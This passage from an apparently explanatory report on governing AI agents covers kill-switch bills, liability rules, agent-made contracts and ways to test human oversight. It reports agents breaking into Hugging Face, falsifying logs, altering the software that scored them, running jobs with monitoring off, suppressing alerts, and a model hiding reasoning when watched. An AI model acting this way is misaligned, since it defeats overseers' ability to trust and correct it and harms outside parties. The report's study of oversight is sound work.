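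Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government is very unlikely to act quickly enough to stop a break-in. He also objects that companies might treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety, that the law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and that a future government could abuse its power over a technology people use to communicate. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) adds that a shutdown could disrupt businesses that depend on the model.

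Supporters emphasise the duty on companies more than the government's order. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models, in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A supporter quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argues that developers who can stop their agents will release products sooner and win customers in riskier markets.

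Thierer is probably right about speed, but companies would have to maintain the shutdown equipment long before any order. OpenAI needed ten days in July to find and stop every version of the models involved, so even a leading developer stood to gain from preparing. The bill is also weak here, because it sets no time limit for a shutdown and doesn't require companies to practise one. OpenAI's later system goes further, with a 35-second limit.

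There is a real danger of abuse with or without the bill. In June, officials used export law to take a model away from everyone without giving specific reasons. A statute with defined triggers, a deadline for reconsideration and a report to Congress would constrain them better, provided it replaced this use of export law. H.R. 9917 doesn't repeal the export powers, so a government could choose whichever law had fewer conditions.

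The bill had at least 11 cosponsors by 5 October, but PolicyRisk lists no roll-call votes on it. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Other federal proposals

Three broader proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). None is law. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a problem without waiting for a report. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

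Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, to block a model, the government would first have to show a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies better against a mistaken order, but a hearing would take time in an emergency.

The federal approach is voluntary for now. A presidential order of June 2026 provides for developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow this process, so they are under pressure to comply.

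### What an order can still limit

In June, officials needed about a day to get from a tip to a shutdown. A refund agent that paid only wrong refunds would cost the retailer $1.7 million in that time, 86 times the loss its board can tolerate. Officials wouldn't issue an emergency order over refunds, but the same delay would apply to a more dangerous agent.

Officials also need to know which company to send an emergency order to. If Hugging Face had called Washington on the first day of the attack, they wouldn't have known, because nobody identified the agents as OpenAI's until a week after the agents had stopped. Better records of which company is running which agent would have helped more than a faster legal procedure.

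Emergency orders work best against harms that keep growing while a model stays available. If criminals were using a public model to find weaknesses in hospital computers, switching it off after a day could prevent most of that month's attacks. An order could also stop a faulty agent that thousands of companies rent from the same developer, or make a developer search for forgotten copies like the one OpenAI missed in July.

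An emergency order comes too late to stop a harm that is complete within minutes, such as a leaked customer list or a destroyed database, but it can still preserve the evidence and prevent a repetition. It can do little about a model whose weights are already public, or one that runs on servers in a country that ignores the order. Authorities have to address these risks before the model runs or the developer publishes it, through rules about testing, permissions and security.

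## Liability and legal rules for agents

A court may take years to rule on something an agent did in a second, and by then it can only decide who pays. But companies know in advance that they may have to pay, and this can change what they build, what they let an agent do and how they insure it.

Suppose a company faces a 1% chance each year that its agent will harm someone and cost it a $10 million judgment. The expected cost is $100,000 a year, so the company has a financial reason to spend up to that much each year on a safeguard that removes the risk, or up to $50,000 on one that halves it. If the company has only $2 million, it can't lose more than that, so removing the risk is worth only $20,000 a year to it, even though the victims' expected loss is still $100,000.

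The incentive also shrinks if victims are unlikely to sue successfully. If only one in four would find out who was responsible and win, the richer company's expected cost falls from $100,000 to $25,000. A slow court has a smaller effect, since a five-year wait for the judgment, at 5% interest, reduces the expected cost to about $78,000.

Managers may care less than this arithmetic suggests, because many will have changed jobs before a court rules. An insurer can bring the cost forward through its prices. It might charge $130,000 a year for cover, but $70,000 if the company installs automatic limits and keeps complete logs. The company then has a reason to do both this year. But the insurer has to check that it does, or the company may take less care because it is insured.

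The retailer loses its own money when the agent overpays refunds, so it has a reason to prevent that even without the threat of a lawsuit. Liability matters for harm to other people, such as customers whose addresses the agent leaks.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. If the refund agent leaked a customer's address, the customer would have to prove different things under different rules:

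| Rule | What the customer must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The retailer's testing, permissions or monitoring fell short of reasonable care, and this caused the harm |
| Strict liability for whoever runs the agent | The retailer's agent caused the harm |
| Strict liability for a defective product | The agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this defect caused the harm |

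If a clerk had approved the leak, a court deciding on negligence could ask what a careful clerk would have noticed. When no person reviewed the action, the court has to examine earlier choices. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) cites a rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, that makes an employer liable for carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or controlling whoever acts for it. By analogy, the retailer could be negligent for giving the agent access to the whole customer list.

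Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a company needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. On this view, the retailer could not defend itself just by saying that nobody could have predicted the leak. Agents have exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so a company should expect that its own might. Kolt is less sure that a foreseeability test suits systems this unpredictable.

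Strict liability spares the court most of this inquiry. It also affects how much companies use agents. Suppose that an agent earns its owner $1 per task and, even when the owner takes reasonable care, causes an average of $2 of harm to outsiders. Under negligence, the owner keeps the dollar and the outsiders bear the loss. Under strict liability, the owner pays for the harm, loses $1 on every task, and has good reason to stop.

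Strict liability can discourage the use of agents that do more good than harm, if most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Blycha and colleagues add that companies may avoid agents if they can't manage or insure the risk. Still, strict liability seems the better rule for harm to outsiders when no person reviewed the action, because the company chose to do without a reviewer and the victims can't see inside the system to prove what went wrong.

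The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether an AI system is defective can consider its ability to keep learning after sale. If the defendant withholds relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed private data, but not purely financial losses, such as a refund that an agent wrongly denied.

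### What courts have decided

In the best-known case about an AI system's mistake, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation in February 2024. Moffatt had booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot wrongly advised that Moffatt could claim a reduced bereavement fare retroactively. The tribunal found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission".

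The legal academic Hedley (2024) cautions in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that the tribunal's decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada hadn't explained how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal had little besides the wrong answer to judge the airline's care by.

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against a beauty clinic whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no person had decided on the answers, and that the website texts used to train it were correct. The court held that the answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct because the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it. The judges added that the clinic would lose even if the test were whether it had taken enough care,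 because patients could be expected to ask about the doctors' qualifications and the clinic had easily fixed the fault with a new instruction and a word filter.

The clinic had switched off the chatbot as soon as it received a consumer group's warning letter in April 2025, 13 months before the judgment. The threat of a lawsuit therefore stopped the chatbot long before the court ruled, though only after the chatbot had made the mistake. The case concerned an injunction rather than compensation, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the clinic can appeal. The judges left open whether a company is liable for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions.

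DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. California has gone further with AB 316, a statute that bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

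Around the start of 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court took a more lenient view, ruling against a user who had sued a chatbot's developer. The chatbot had invented a university campus, then promised him compensation if it was wrong. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault and actual harm. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the judges feared strict liability could hinder innovation.

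Liability for an AI agent's actions can depend on technical details, as a US ruling shows. Perplexity's shopping assistant browsed and bought goods on Amazon for its users, and Amazon sued under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the user, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant ran in the user's browser, sent screenshots to Perplexity and received instructions back. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

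The court decided only whether to block the assistant before trial, and it left open claims for breach of contract or other harm. A court might also rule differently on more autonomous agents. But the ruling gives developers a reason to route an agent's traffic through customers' computers, which moves some legal risk away from the developer without making the agent safer.

Larger cases are still in progress. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI recruitment software had acted as an employer's agent. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. A ruling would be much stronger evidence of how courts will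 treat dangerous agents than the chatbot cases are.

### Contracts made by agents

An agent can also commit its owner to a deal that nobody read. UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law commission, adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 to offer countries standard rules for such deals. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

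An optional article deals with errors. Suppose another of the retailer's agents sets prices and offers a $900 television for $9. A customer couldn't rely on the offer if the retailer could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that it was a mistake. A price of $9 would probably meet both conditions. At $810, a customer could reasonably think the offer was an ordinary discount, and the retailer would have to honour it.

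The test is harder to apply when the buyer is also a machine. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a program that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange, which then cancelled the trades. Most of the judges asked what the program's author had known, found that he hadn't known the buyers would be mistaken, and held that the exchange had no right to cancel. That approach suits a program that follows fixed instructions, but the developer of a modern agent may have no idea what deals it will make.

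The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, gives some protection to people who make mistakes when dealing with machines. Someone who orders ten televisions instead of one can cancel if the seller's system gave no chance to correct the error. The customer must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. This rule doesn't help a company whose own agent made the mistake.

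A company can limit what its agent is able to promise. In the Hangzhou case, the chatbot's promise of compensation didn't bind the developer, partly because the developer had never authorised the chatbot to make commitments. The retailer would be safer if it told customers before they buy that a clerk must confirm large refunds, since they would then have little basis for relying on the agent's promise alone.

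### Can the law control an agent?

Lawyers and economists have long studied how to control someone who acts on another's behalf, such as a broker or a company director. Kolt applies their theories to AI agents and argues that the usual methods work less well.

An employer can motivate a salesperson with a bonus, but an AI agent has no inherent desire for money, and designers who gave it one would create the conflict of interest that bonuses are meant to reduce. Agents also often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty, and a bonus wouldn't prevent those failures. For example, Gardhouse and colleagues describe a later version of Anthropic's vending machine experiment, at the Wall Street Journal's offices, in which the agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

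Monitoring gets more expensive when agents are fast and numerous, and less useful when people can't tell why an agent made a decision. A company can use other AI systems as monitors, but Kolt warns that these can fail in the same ways. Punishment also has little effect, because an agent has no savings or freedom to lose. A company can shut down an agent, but this may be costly if the business depends on it.

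Kolt's response has three parts, which he calls inclusivity, visibility and liability. He argues that agents should serve more than their user's interests, though he leaves open whose interests count and how to weigh them. Companies should give agents identifiers, record what they do and let outside auditors examine the underlying models. Courts should divide liability among developers, operators and users according to how well each could have prevented the harm and how much each can pay. Kolt warns that simply copying agency law could let a company escape liability by failing to control its agent, because under that law an employer is less likely to be liable for someone it controls less.

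Courts can deter the company that runs an AI agent, so they don't need to deter the agent itself. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company has to honour a contract that an employee signs in its name, and Schneier and Sanders see no reason to excuse the company because it used software. Companies care about money and reputation, and they can respond to liability by changing the agent's training and permissions.

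In some ways, an agent is also easier to investigate than an employee. Kolt notes that developers can make it record its activities automatically and can run experiments on it that would be impossible with people. Engineers who have kept the model and inputs can rerun a bad decision a thousand times to look for the cause.

This reply deals well with incentives and punishment, but only partly with monitoring. A company that can't tell which actions are harmful won't know what precautions to take, however much it fears a lawsuit, but it can still run fewer agents or give them less access. Strict liability encourages this more than negligence does, because the company also pays for harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent. Kolt's argument therefore supports strict liability more than it supports abandoning the courts, and he wants to hold companies and users responsible.

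### Training agents to follow the law

Some lawyers want agents designed to obey the law directly, as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI*. An accountant may refuse when a dishonest manager asks for forged invoices, but an agent that does whatever it is told would forge them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) worry particularly about officials giving agents government power. Before that happens, they want proof that the agents will obey the law even when someone orders them not to.

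A developer could train a model on legal and illegal requests, reward it for refusing the illegal ones or finding a lawful alternative, and test it on new cases. The training wouldn't need to cover every law, since O'Keefe explained in a discussion of *Law-Following AI 1* that he meant a defined set of rules. A critic replied that an AI system following human preferences would already obey any law that was obviously a good idea. That depends on whose preferences the system follows, since a manager might want it to forge invoices.

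O'Keefe and colleagues would also give agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spanish law. But an agent with no assets cannot compensate anyone it harms, so the company should remain liable. Training is also an uncertain safeguard, because a model may refuse every illegal request in a test and still break the law during a long task. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face while working on an evaluation.

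### Checking actions against legal code

Another approach is to check each action with software outside the agent. Singapore's SAFR design, for instance, checks actions against rules that include regulations. Blycha and colleagues propose a more elaborate system, in which companies register each agent under an identified person or organisation accountable for it. Before an action goes ahead, software compares it with machine-readable contracts and the law in force at that moment. Blycha and colleagues list real-world testing among the open questions.

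Such software could enforce some parts of EU consumer law more easily than others. Someone who buys goods online can usually withdraw from the purchase within 14 days of delivery. A programmer can write that rule as a calculation, and the payment system can stop the agent from refusing a refund on day ten merely because the customer has changed their mind. But the retailer may refund less if the customer handled the goods more than was necessary to see what they were and how they worked. That rule is harder to program because it takes judgment to decide, for example, whether a customer only tried on a dress or wore it to a party.

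"Reasonable care" is harder still, because it often describes how a company prepared rather than a single action. A check at the moment of payment cannot establish whether the retailer tested its agent properly last month. Lawmakers could replace part of the standard with a definite rule, such as a minimum number of tests, but companies might then do only the minimum even when the danger justified more. An AI system could instead predict how a judge would rule. Kolt quotes the scholars Gervais and Nay, who expect such systems to handle most everyday situations but never the highly ambiguous cases that need a human court. Those cases should wait for a person if the possible harm is serious.

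When laws are written as code, someone also has to keep the code up to date. Companies that write their own versions may choose interpretations that suit them, but an error in a single official version published by the government can affect everyone. For example, from 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used government software that calculated welfare debts partly by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year, although many had earned it unevenly. The method was unlawful, but it stayed in use for about four years and produced false debts for hundreds of thousands of people.

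The government could sensibly publish the code with the text of each new law and name an office to correct the code after court rulings. Companies would record which version they used. A court may still decide later that the code never matched the law's meaning. Passing the check should count as evidence of care, but it shouldn't make the company immune, or nobody would have much reason to look for errors in the code.

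### Where liability fails

The incentive to take care is weakest when a company could cause far more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a company worth $50 million runs an agent with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $50,000. It has no financial reason to spend $1 million a year on a safeguard, even if the safeguard would save others far more than that. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers won't cover unlimited losses. US nuclear plant operators have to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident, but the law still caps their total liability.

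Liability also fails when nobody can trace the harm. Hugging Face couldn't have sued OpenAI until it learned whose agents had attacked it. If agents from five companies contribute to one loss, each company's logs may show only a harmless part. When victims can trace only one case in four, a court would have to award four times the damage to restore companies' full incentive to prevent harm, and more companies would be unable to pay. A better rule would require companies to keep logs and presume fault when they haven't.

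Money can't repair some losses. Damages may support a dead person's family, but they can't bring the person back or make a leaked medical record private again. The threat of having to pay damages can still prevent such harm if the company recognises the risk. A company that wrongly believes the chance of harm is one in a million will spend almost nothing on prevention, however large the judgment would be, and a court will correct that mistake only after the loss.

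## Testing whether the oversight works

An insurer that charges less for good oversight needs to know whether a company's oversight works. Policies and organisation charts can't show this. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on research into organisations that adopt procedures to look legitimate and then ignore them. For example, a committee may meet every month without influencing anything. An outsider has to test the oversight on real work to find out whether it is effective.

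### Tracing one real decision

The simplest test is to trace one action back to the people responsible for it. An outsider should choose the action and start from its effect. An auditor at a retailer, for example, might pick a refund at random from the bank's records, then ask which agent paid it, who owns that agent, who approved its permissions and which limits applied. The documents showing the agent's owner, approval and limits should date from before the refund.

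An auditor who works from the agent register will miss any agent that isn't on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, though a vendor of control tools paid for it, so the figure is rough. The auditor should also avoid relying on logs that the agent could edit. In July, OpenAI's agents falsified their activity logs and altered the software that scored them.

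A trace can reveal work that a safeguard doesn't cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap, which went unnoticed for eleven months according to the blog rud.is (2026). Tracing any one of those chats could have shown that the filters hadn't checked it. But if contractors had produced 1% of all chats, an auditor would have needed to pick about 300 at random for a 95% chance of including one of theirs. A single clean trace is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard covers everything.

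### Timing a stop

In a stop drill, the auditor sets off a harmless fault without warning and times the response. At the retailer, a copy of the refund agent could start paying a test account fast enough to raise an alert. The auditor would note when the alert came, when someone ordered a stop, and when the last payment reached the account, since a control screen might show "stopped" while queued payments were still going out.

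The drill shouldn't begin with a manager's order, because that would leave out the time staff take to decide. Some drills should take place at night or on weekends, and some should include a forgotten second copy of the agent.

A few successes are weak evidence here too. If staff met the retailer's 16-minute limit in all five surprise drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The retailer can't run hundreds of drills, so it should investigate every slow one.

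### Planting flaws in airports

A seeded-flaw test shows whether reviewers notice subtle errors, which a drill with an obvious fault doesn't. Testers plant known errors among real work and count how many the reviewers catch.

Many airports use software that plants a picture of a gun or bomb in the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this measures screeners' performance and gives them practice at finding things they almost never see. Airports also run covert tests in which staff try to carry weapons or fake bombs through a checkpoint.

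The US government classifies its detection rates for airport screening, so most public figures come from leaks. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 covert tests. Two years later, ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80%.

The screeners' employer, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), had been getting better results from its own tests. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, notes that TSA decided these pass rates were probably too high. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) helps explain why. TSA had local airport staff and visiting headquarters staff run the same tests. At passenger checkpoints, screeners caught more when local staff ran the tests in each of three six-month periods, and the gap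 was larger than TSA allowed. One screener told GAO that colleagues often recognised a test because local staff always used the same bag. At another airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint.

TSA's inspection office tested more carefully. It warned the airport's security director only just before a test, tried several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round, because word of a test spreads. But testing doesn't fix the weaknesses it finds. By September 2018, TSA had formally resolved none of the nine weaknesses the office had submitted to the agency's process for fixing them. In some cases TSA took up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

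### Planting flaws in laboratories

US clinical laboratories have to analyse test samples whose contents only the organisers know. Staff usually know these samples are tests, but they still make mistakes. In *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories*, the share of disorders that laboratories correctly identified ranged from 82.4% to 91.0%. They did worse when the signs were subtle, and a minority of them made most of the errors.

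Laboratories measured lead in blood less accurately when they didn't know they were being tested. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing*, sent up to 42 laboratories the same blood samples twice, once openly and once disguised as ordinary patients' samples. The laboratories got unacceptable results on 4.5% of the open samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones, though Parsons and colleagues considered most of the differences too small to matter to a patient.

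### Why people do better when they suspect a test

People who know they are taking a test put in extra effort. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, some laboratories analyse a test sample several times and report the average, but would analyse a real one only once. Others reportedly stop their ordinary work and recalibrate their instruments. A reviewer of AI agents who suspected a test could similarly read a transcript twice or ask a colleague.

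People also find more targets when they expect to find them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary trials, 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 trials with known answers and told students how they had done, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms. A later experiment used two kinds of target, and students improved more on the kind the researchers had planted more often.

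Planting errors often makes reviewers more alert, but their catch rate then no longer shows how well they catch real errors. A clerk who meets three planted errors an hour will probably catch a larger share than a clerk who meets one real error a week, and may not get better at spotting new kinds of error. The retailer could plant varied errors often as practice and use rare, unannounced ones to measure the catch rate.

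The rare planted cases have to look real. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Houston Forensic Science Center studied how real evidence reaches each of its sections before it disguised any test cases. At the retailer, a planted refund should arrive in the clerk's usual queue with a plausible order history. Someone outside the team should keep a sealed list of the plants and, before any money leaves the account, withdraw those the clerk misses. Staff should treat every alarm as real until that person confirms otherwise.

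### What 60 catches prove

If reviewers catch all 60 planted flaws, their miss rate could still be as high as 5%, by the 3/n rule. If they catch 57, it could be as high as 12%. To show that it is below 1%, they would have to catch 300 out of 300.

Small review teams can't collect that evidence quickly. Anthropic's staff read about 50 transcripts a week. If one in 20 were planted, they would need 24 weeks to read 60 planted transcripts and more than two years to read 300. The retailer's clerks check 576 refunds a day, so if 1% were planted, they would check 60 planted refunds in about ten days. The board's rule of stopping the agent after two wrong refunds depends on clerks recognising most errors, and this test would show whether they do.

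These figures apply only to flaws like the planted ones. *Blind testing in firearms* cites several scholars who consider standard forensic tests too easy. A team that catches 300 clumsy errors may still miss a carefully hidden one, so whoever plants the flaws should include some that they expect reviewers to miss.

Pistillo and colleagues, at Apollo Research, propose planting flaws across all of an AI company's agent activity, such as a backdoor in a code change. The company would report the share of these flaws that both its AI monitors and its human reviewers missed. Unlike a test of the monitors alone, this would include activity that the monitors don't cover.

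The count could still make a company's oversight look better than it is. Suppose the company plants 300 flaws and its monitors flag 270, but reviewers dismiss 54 of those as false alarms. Staff also find six of the 30 flaws that the monitors missed. That leaves 24 flaws, or 8%, that neither the monitors nor staff found. The 54 dismissed flaws also go uncorrected, so 78 flaws, or 26%, get through. The company should publish both figures.

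### What AI companies have tested

AI companies' tests of oversight have mostly covered their monitoring software. Apollo planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to see what the automatic reviewers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools would miss. OpenAI tested its internal monitor on agents that tried to sabotage code. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor got a perfect score, but that OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several ways.

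According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They quote Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its AI summaries and human review. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Anthropic did plant dangerous commands in its study of coding testers, but the testers were paid outsiders rather than its safety staff, and trained reviewers may do much better.

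Anthropic also gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and had it write a review of the risk report. Such a review may uncover inconsistencies, but it can't show whether a tired person would spot a backdoor.

Monitoring also has gaps. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched jobs with monitoring switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use, so some uses remain uncovered. Testers should plant flaws in unmonitored work too.

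Outsiders have begun to examine these arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that agents inside the companies would start running without permission. A future round could test the human reviewers with seeded flaws. Apollo would probably gain work if such tests became standard, but the companies' own statements support its point that human review is largely untested.

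### Flooding the reviewers

Reviewers who do well on a quiet day may fail in a serious incident. An overload test sends them far more alerts than they can read, including a few serious ones, while a second team handles the real alerts.

Suppose the auditor sends 5,000 alerts, ten of them serious, to a team that reads 40 an hour. If the team reads them in random order, it will take more than 11 hours on average, and about 455 alerts, to reach a serious one. Sorting the alerts by severity or cause should shorten this. The auditor can also compare the share of planted flaws that reviewers recognise under this load with the share they recognise on a normal day.

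The retailer has less than 17 minutes to stop an agent that pays only wrong refunds, so when many alerts arrive at once, its staff should stop the agent first and read the alerts afterwards. A team that works through the queue while the agent keeps running fails the test, even if it eventually finds all ten.

### Asking what a challenge changed

An auditor can ask the board for every decision it changed in the past year because of an objection, and compare the proposals before and after. A change counts if it altered what the agent may do, such as a lower spending limit or a later release. Changes of wording don't count, and neither do cuts that a team expected when it padded its request. The objection also has to come before the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company may log an objection afterwards, when it can no longer have any effect, so that the company appears to have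 listened.

The number of times a board stopped something is harder to interpret. A high number may mean that the board is vigilant, or that the teams below it keep sending it bad proposals.

An auditor can also plant flawed proposals and count how many the board rejects, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest. A board that received one a month and rejected all 12 in a year could still be missing up to 22% of flawed proposals. But if the board approved even two or three, the retailer would know not to rely on it alone.

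### A name, a date, a number and a stop

Rosenbacke and three colleagues propose a standard for judging what companies say about their oversight. An answer must include a named person who is responsible for the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has neither used nor tested a stop can say so, and they prefer "we have not yet stopped anything" to a description of a process. They would publish anything less as a non-answer. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, so those three could benefit if companies adopted the standard.

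Until a named person uses their authority, there is only a document saying they have it. An auditor can test that authority by asking the person to order a stop during a drill and seeing whether staff obey.

A date on a promise is documentation too, but it lets outsiders compare the promise with what happened next. OpenAI's 30-minute rule was dated, for example, so outsiders could tell that it was already in place during the September incident.

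The rate at which people miss disguised flaws measures how well they detect problems, which makes it more useful than a count of forty recorded decisions, which shows only that someone keeps records. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want laboratories to publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A widening gap between the two times would be a useful warning, though they acknowledge that a long review can be inadequate and a short one excellent.

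A tested stop is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence of control, but only for conditions like those of the test. OpenAI's September pause, for example, didn't show that the night shift could stop one agent in time.

A company could meet all four requirements and still be bad at noticing trouble. The retailer might name its head of customer payments, give a date in March, report 40 recorded decisions and pass a stop drill, while its clerks missed nine out of ten errors. The standard would be better if the number reported had to be the share of disguised flaws that reviewers miss in a test.

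### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds | They aren't reading the requests | Plant flaws among real requests |
| A team catches every flaw in a small test | The test was too small or too easy | Plant more flaws, including subtle ones |
| Local staff report much better results than outside testers | Reviewers recognise the local tests | Have outsiders plant the same flaws in disguise |
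| The company times a stop from the decision to stop | The delay comes before the decision | Time a surprise drill from the first harmful action |
| Nobody can say when anyone last used the stop | It may not work, or staff may be afraid to use it | Run a drill at night or on a weekend |
| Alerts multiply but people review the same number of cases | Software decides what people see, or a backlog is growing | Flood the reviewers and plant serious cases in the queue |
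| Bank or server records show an agent that isn't in the register | Some agents run without an owner or limits | Trace actions picked at random from those records |
| Objections have later dates than the decisions | Staff record dissent only for the file | Trace one decision using records that nobody can backdate |
| The board changes only the wording of proposals | Challenges have no effect | Submit flawed proposals and count how many it rejects |
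| Weaknesses from the last test are still open months later | Nobody has to act on the results | Repeat the same test |

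## When slow oversight is no longer enough

A retailer probably oversees its refund agent well enough if its clerks catch most planted errors and its night shift can stop the agent within ten minutes. The same methods can fail with more capable agents. They work only while people can repair the damage, notice it, keep up with the alerts, trust the evidence, understand the system and reach whoever runs it.

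### Where the methods break down

Stopping an agent achieves little once it has done permanent damage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to build a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Shutting down the agents wouldn't give the owners their computers back. Agents have already done smaller things that nobody could undo. For instance, OpenAI quickly closed the post that its long-running model put on GitHub, but other contestants had already read it.

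Some harm goes undetected, and a review board that met every day instead of every month would still see the same reassuring results. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model could recognise a safety test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it. Pistillo and colleagues add that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned, such as "Hacker-Opus".

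Agents can also produce far more than people can read. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had worked together for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to finish. Nobody had to read it all, because software could check the finished proof. But if the same agents had spent 88 hours rewriting a bank's code, no such check could have shown that every change was harmless.

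Reviewers may depend on evidence that agents have shaped. OpenAI's agents falsified their activity logs in July, and Pistillo and colleagues cite a later OpenAI report about the suppression of monitoring alerts. Evidence can also mislead reviewers without any deception. AI companies already use agents to create some of the tests for new models, filter the results and summarise them. If the summarising agent misses a fault, anyone who reads only the summary won't learn of it.

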